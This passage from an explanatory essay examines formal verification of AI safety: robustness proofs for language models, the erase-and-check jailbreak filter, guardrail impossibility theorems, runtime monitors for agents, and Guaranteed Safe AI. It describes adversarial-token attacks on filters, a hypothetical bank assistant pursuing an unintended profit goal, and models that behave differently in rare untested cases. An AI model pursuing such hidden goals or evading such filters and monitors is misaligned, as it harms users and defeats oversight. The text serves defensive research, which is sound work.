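ISO/IEC 24029-2, the 2023 standard on proving robustness described earlier, deals most directly with formal methods. Fink and colleagues say that this series of standards and one for road vehicles recommend formal verification for high-risk systems. A recommendation in a voluntary standard is binding only if a law, regulator or contract makes it so.

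| Document | Status in late 2026 | Position on proof |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | Issue 2 published in March 2024, Issue 3 proposed in June 2026 | Asks for evidence of robustness, no general duty to prove it |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Not final |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published in 2023 | Explains how to use formal methods, voluntary |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Adopted, with high-risk duties postponed | Not required |

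None of the published documents therefore makes a proof of robustness a general requirement. A regulator could reasonably require one for networks as small as those in ACAS Xu, since verifiers now finish each check within two minutes. A similar requirement would exclude most large networks that process camera images, because no current method can prove them robust to realistic changes without a large loss of accuracy.

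EASA instead wants the amount of evidence to match the risk and how much people rely on the system. It says that tools whose outputs are fully and independently checked may not need to be qualified. Christensen and colleagues report that developers have so far shown that machine learning can satisfy conventional aviation assurance only up to level C, for selected applications such as recognising runway signs. The scale runs from E to A, with A reserved for functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

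## Language models and general-purpose AI

Unlike the aircraft networks, which take five measurements and choose among five pieces of advice, a language model takes text of almost any length and writes more text, and people use it for tasks that its developers never listed. The first premise of the safety argument, that harm would come through a changed or erratic output, is true of only some of the harms from language models. If a model refuses a dangerous request but complies with a slightly altered version, the harm comes from instability, and a robustness guarantee could in principle prevent it. Such a guarantee would not help if a model gave every customer the same bad financial advice.

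### Text as an input

Methods for images assume that inputs are fixed-length lists of numbers that can change by any small amount. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and no token lies halfway between two others. The model replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding, so a verifier can draw a box around the embedding. A small box may contain no other token's embedding, and then the guarantee covers no change that anyone could type. A box large enough to contain five alternative words also contains mixtures of them that no text can produce, and the verifier has to prove the property for those too.

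Changes in length cause a further problem. Inserting one token at the start of a text shifts every later token by one position, so nearly all the numbers representing the text change, and their total increases. Certificates for text therefore often measure the size of a change by the number of edits instead of by a norm.

### Attention and size

Most language models are transformers, whose attention layers let each token draw on the others. An attention layer replaces the numbers at each position with a weighted average over all positions, and calculates the weights from the numbers themselves. In a stripped-down version with one number per token, the output at the first position is

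$$o_1 = \frac{\sum_j e^{x_1 x_j}\, x_j}{\sum_j e^{x_1 x_j}}$$

Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 10 and −10. The three weights are equal, so the output is 0. Raising the first value from 0 to 0.1 gives the second token 66% of the weight and the third only 9%, so the output rises to about 5.8, or 58 times the change in the input. If the other two values are 100 and −100, a change of 0.01 moves the output by about 57.5, or 5,750 times the change in the input.

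In general, if the other two values are s and −s, the layer multiplies a tiny change in the first value by (1 + 2s²)/3. This factor grows without limit as s grows, so ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues therefore make an exception for attention when they say that networks built from standard layers are Lipschitz.

Engineers can restore a finite constant by limiting the values. With s at most 10, the factor in this example never exceeds 67. But if each of 32 layers could magnify a change 67 times, the product of the constants would be about 10⁵⁸, and the certified radius would be too small to be useful.

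Verifiers that bound outputs over a small input set do not need a global Lipschitz constant, and α,β-CROWN supports transformers. Model size is the greater obstacle for these verifiers. α,β-CROWN left many problems unsolved even on the small vision transformers in the 2026 competition, which had at most 76,000 parameters. The smallest version of Llama 2, a language model from 2023, has 7 billion parameters, about 90,000 times as many.

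### What counts as the same answer

A robustness guarantee for a classifier can require that its answer stay the same, but a language model can give the same answer in different words, such as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris". Most language models also generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different texts. Requiring identical wording would therefore be too strict, but a guarantee that allowed a few changed words could permit an added "not" that reverses medical advice.

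One could treat each step of text generation as a classification, in which the model picks the next token from its vocabulary, and certify every choice. An answer of 500 tokens then needs 500 certificates. If each step independently had a 99% chance of being certified, the chance of certifying all 500 would be below 1%. Once a single token changes, the model also generates the rest of the answer from different preceding text.

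Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "same output" for free text that a verifier could use, so most existing certificates for language instead cover a classifier that works alongside the language model.

### A small classifier for sentences

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, both leading programs settled every problem in the safeNLP benchmark, which uses a sentence classifier. The classifier has only about 4,000 parameters because a separate language model first turns each sentence into an embedding, and the classifier only has to label that embedding. The programs verify only the classifier.

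A proof that the label stays the same throughout a box of embeddings is useful if the embeddings of reworded sentences fall inside the box. Engineers can test this by rewording the sentence 100 times and computing the embeddings, but they could then simply run the classifier on those embeddings to get the labels. The proof adds something only if they can argue that untested rewordings will also fall inside the box, and that argument concerns the much larger embedding model, which the verification did not cover. The box may also contain embeddings of sentences with a different meaning, for which the guaranteed label is wrong.

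### Filters for harmful prompts

People have repeatedly found ways past the safeguards of language models. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces erase-and-check, a filter with a guarantee against one kind of change, adding a limited number of tokens to a harmful prompt.

The procedure uses an ordinary filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. In the simplest version, the attacker may add up to 20 tokens at the end of a prompt. The procedure runs the filter on the prompt it receives, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. If the filter flags any of these 21 texts, the procedure labels the prompt as harmful. One of the 21 is the original prompt, so if the filter flags the original, the procedure flags every extended version. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 21 runs of the filter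 are enough to cover about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token endings.

The guarantee requires no analysis of the filter's internals, so the filter can be any size and have any number of attention layers. The certified accuracy on harmful prompts is at least the filter's ordinary accuracy on them. Kumar and colleagues measured this ordinary accuracy on a standard collection of harmful prompts. It was 92% for Llama 2, which they asked to act as the filter, and 100% for DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the purpose. Because Llama 2's answers are partly random, they estimated its figure from 60,000 samples, with an error below one percentage point at 99.9% confidence.

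For images, certified accuracy falls as the permitted change grows. With Kumar and colleagues' procedure for prompts, it stays the same for any number of added tokens, but as that number grows, the procedure needs more computation and the risk of false alarms rises. If each of 21 checks had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging a safe prompt, the procedure would flag 19% of safe prompts. Kumar and colleagues reduced this risk by also training DistilBERT on shortened safe prompts. When the procedure erased up to 20 tokens from the end, it labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly using Llama 2 and 98% using DistilBERT.

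Covering more places where tokens might go takes many more checks. The table gives approximate numbers for a received prompt of 100 tokens.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Most tokens added | Texts to check |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | About 2,000 |
| Anywhere, separately | 3 | About 167,000 |
| Anywhere, separately | 20 | More than 10²⁰ |

Kumar and colleagues also tested faster versions that check only some of the texts. One detected over 90% of the attacks they tried while checking 30% of the texts, but it has no guarantee.

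Erase-and-check guarantees that additions cannot make a recognised harmful prompt look safe, but someone could still make a safe prompt look harmful. The researchers see little reason for a user to do this, and giving up the second guarantee let them certify much more than randomized smoothing did in their comparison. The condition they prove is therefore closer to a safety requirement than to ordinary robustness, which would protect both labels equally.

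The guarantee applies only to prompts that the filter already recognises as harmful, and it covers added tokens but not rewording. If an attacker tried ten harmful prompts drawn at random from the collection used for testing, with nothing added, there would be a 57% chance that the Llama 2 filter missed at least one. The 100% figure for DistilBERT is weak evidence of how it would perform on other kinds of harmful prompt, since its training examples came from the same collection. The guarantee also does not cover what the language model writes in reply to a prompt that passes the filter.

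### Wrong goals pursued consistently

A filter protects against users who want a model to misbehave, but many people who worry about advanced AI are more concerned about a model that pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Such a model can be perfectly robust. Suppose a bank's assistant has learned to recommend the most profitable loan instead of the most suitable one, however customers phrase their questions. A robustness guarantee would hold because the recommendation doesn't change across the input set, and training for robustness could make the behaviour harder to disturb.

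The guarantee would also not detect a model that behaves well in nearly all situations and badly in a few. Such a model might be stable around every prompt that anyone has tested and equally stable around the prompts that lead it to cause harm, so the first premise is false for this class of risks.

Defenders of verification can reply that worst-case methods do not have to be about sameness. Instead of comparing two outputs, the condition can name the outputs that must never occur:

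$$\text{for all } x \in S:\quad f(x) \notin H$$

where H is a set of harmful outputs. The third aircraft requirement had this form, because it ruled out "clear of conflict" without referring to any other output. A model with a wrong goal fails such a test if the goal ever leads it into H from an input in S.

This kind of proof would be most valuable for rare harmful acts. Ordinary testing can catch harmful behaviour that appears in most conversations, if the testers recognise it and the model behaves the same way when tested. But if a model handles 100 million requests a day and does something harmful once in ten million, it commits ten harmful acts a day. Testers would need about 30 million random requests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in ten million. Kohli and colleagues' case for worst-case assurance applies fully here. The difficulty then becomes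 defining H precisely enough for a program to check.

### Defining harm

For some definitions of harm, no program can block every harmful output and let every other output pass. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider a guard that enforces a policy by reading each output of a language model and either blocking it or letting it pass. They prove that, if the model can produce every possible string, an error-free guard exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether any given string breaks the policy.

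A list of banned phrases meets this condition, but a ban on programs that would delete a user's files does not. For any program P, one can write a new program that simulates P without touching the user's files, then deletes them if and only if P finishes. A guard that judged every program correctly could therefore be used to determine which programs finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs. Any guard that blocks all outputs forbidden by such a policy must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

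The theorem matters less in practice than this may suggest. If a model's outputs have a maximum length, the forbidden ones form a finite set, and an exact guard exists, although nobody may know how to build it. Amer and colleagues also show that, for any probability distribution over outputs, some guard blocks everything forbidden and has an arbitrarily small probability of wrongly blocking a permitted output. This guard passes only the permitted members of a large finite list that covers nearly all the outputs likely to occur, but no general method constructs such a list.

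Watching what a program does is easier than predicting it. A monitor that checks every action before it happens can enforce an exact ban on deleting files by stopping the program when it is about to delete one. This works only if the policy names the harmful actions. Some programs do harm through ordinary operations, such as writing a file with dangerous contents, and then the monitor has to evaluate the contents.

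Research on AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, has developed in the same direction. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies on verifying agents' plans and describes monitoring during use as the most mature approach and the only one with demonstrated use in production. The guarantees from monitoring cover one step or a few. In one study, intercepting most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably ensure that the agent completed the task safely. For example, an agent might cancel a customer's old booking before the monitor blocks its payment for the new one. The survey also finds that programs that translate ordinary language into formal requirements usually get the syntax right but often get the meaning wrong, so a verifier may then prove the wrong thing.

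### The NIST proof

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". The proof, in Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the result that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. In the paper, "alignment" means only that the system processes acceptable prompts and blocks the others.

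The main theorem assumes that prompts can have any length, that computing power is unlimited and that the policy blocks infinitely many prompts. It shows that when n is large, no checker can prove of any blocked prompt x that "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits", even though this is true of infinitely many blocked prompts. Suppose a checker could prove it for some blocked prompt, with n equal to a million. A short program could search through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it found such a proof, and then print the prompt. Storing the number n takes 20 bits, and the rest of the program might take 10,000, so the program would print a prompt that supposedly no program below a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

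Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from the theorem. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful. A filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that prints it, and the prompts in the theorem are, by definition, ones that the policy already blocks. For example, a rule against any prompt that contains the word "password" blocks infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies to it, yet a one-line program can enforce it without error. Amer and colleagues' theorem supports the narrower claim that no guard can be exact for certain policies. Even for those policies, a guard can block everything forbidden if its users accept that it also blocks some harmless outputs.

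A second theorem covers real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. It uses the same unprovable statement, so the same objection applies. The set of prompts is now finite, and a complete list of the forbidden ones would be an exact filter. With a limit of 128,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible prompts has about 600,000 digits, so nobody could write that list, but an exact filter is still logically possible.

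Neither theorem limits a robustness guarantee over a bounded input set. Erase-and-check covers all 10⁹⁰ endings of up to 20 tokens for every prompt that its filter recognises as harmful, and complete verifiers can in principle settle any question about a ReLU network on a box of inputs. NIST recommends that developers keep searching for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails and plan to limit the damage when a defence fails. The long record of broken defences is a good reason to follow this advice, even without the theorems.

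### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Some researchers want proofs about what an AI system does to the world, not only about its outputs. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that provably safe infrastructure could counter a wide range of catastrophic risks. In one of their examples, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus and hires a laboratory to make it, but DNA-synthesis machines with built-in proofs of safety prevent this.

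*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) develops the idea into a general framework with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the lane-keeping example from the previous section, the world model is the equation for how the vehicle drifts, the specification is that it stays within 1 metre of the centre, and the proof checks a single step. The framework is meant to do the same for far more capable systems in far more complicated surroundings. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* describes a British public programme with related aims, which funds both work on theoretical foundations and teams that apply current tools to real problems.

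The framework avoids two problems described earlier. It does not require outputs to stay the same, and a system that consistently pursued a harmful goal would fail the specification, as long as the specification and world model captured the harm.

Dickson doubts that anyone can build such world models soon. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas the most important threats involve human bodies, minds and societies. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of that risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

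Biological simulations are still far from able to predict precisely whether a new virus would harm people, which Dickson argues would require simulating a whole body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A model also needs data about the starting conditions, which may be just as hard to get. Even with a correct proof about a synthesis machine, the owner would still have to establish that the physical machine matches the one in the proof. Zero-knowledge certificates have the same problem, since they cannot show that a company is running the network it committed to.

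A commenter on the essay objects that Dickson argues against a much broader claim than the one that needs proving. Showing that a machine cannot make certain known pathogens requires comparing the requested sequence with a list, which a program can do exactly. It does not require simulating the human body. The objection is fair for that example, but the narrower property gives less protection, since a list of known pathogens will not catch a new one.

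In another comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replies that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified, instead of trying to verify whatever they have already built. Certified training and Lipschitz-bounded networks follow this principle. So does a rule that an agent may run only programs that finish within a fixed number of steps, because the argument from Turing's theorem does not apply to such programs. In image recognition, designing for verification has greatly reduced accuracy. No one has yet built a general-purpose language model this way, so how much performance it would lose is unknown.

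Dickson's objections are strongest for harms that depend on human decisions, such as misinformation. A true photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, so a specification would have to describe what viewers already believe. The objections are much weaker where engineers can write down the physics, as they can for aircraft.

### Proofs written by AI

Dickson accepted that AI would probably help with proving theorems, but expected little help with modelling and specification before superintelligence, if at all. AI now writes proofs on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180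 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes AI agents that produced over 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three existing programs, with almost no human labour, and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.

These proofs concern ordinary code, not learned weights. A programmer writes a loop for a reason, and a proof can rely on that reason, for example by showing that a counter never runs past the end of a list. An individual weight in a language model has no stated purpose for a proof to rely on. AI could prove that the software running a model multiplies its matrices correctly, which would show that the computer calculates the function defined by the weights, but not that the function's answers are harmless.

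Making proofs easier to produce has not removed the problem of specifying what to prove, either. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit a benchmark for generating verified code and found that the reference specification was arguably wrong in 80 of its 161 entries. A program could be correctly proved to meet one of those specifications and still do the wrong thing. The benchmark's tasks are also much easier to specify than a requirement such as "do no harm".

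AI-written proofs can still help with the fifth premise, that a guarantee holds for the running program. Tobler and colleagues kept their certifier short because formal verification takes much effort. If AI does most of that work, engineers could verify much larger certifiers. They could also prove that the software around an agent passes every action to a monitor before carrying it out, which Amer and colleagues' exact monitor requires.
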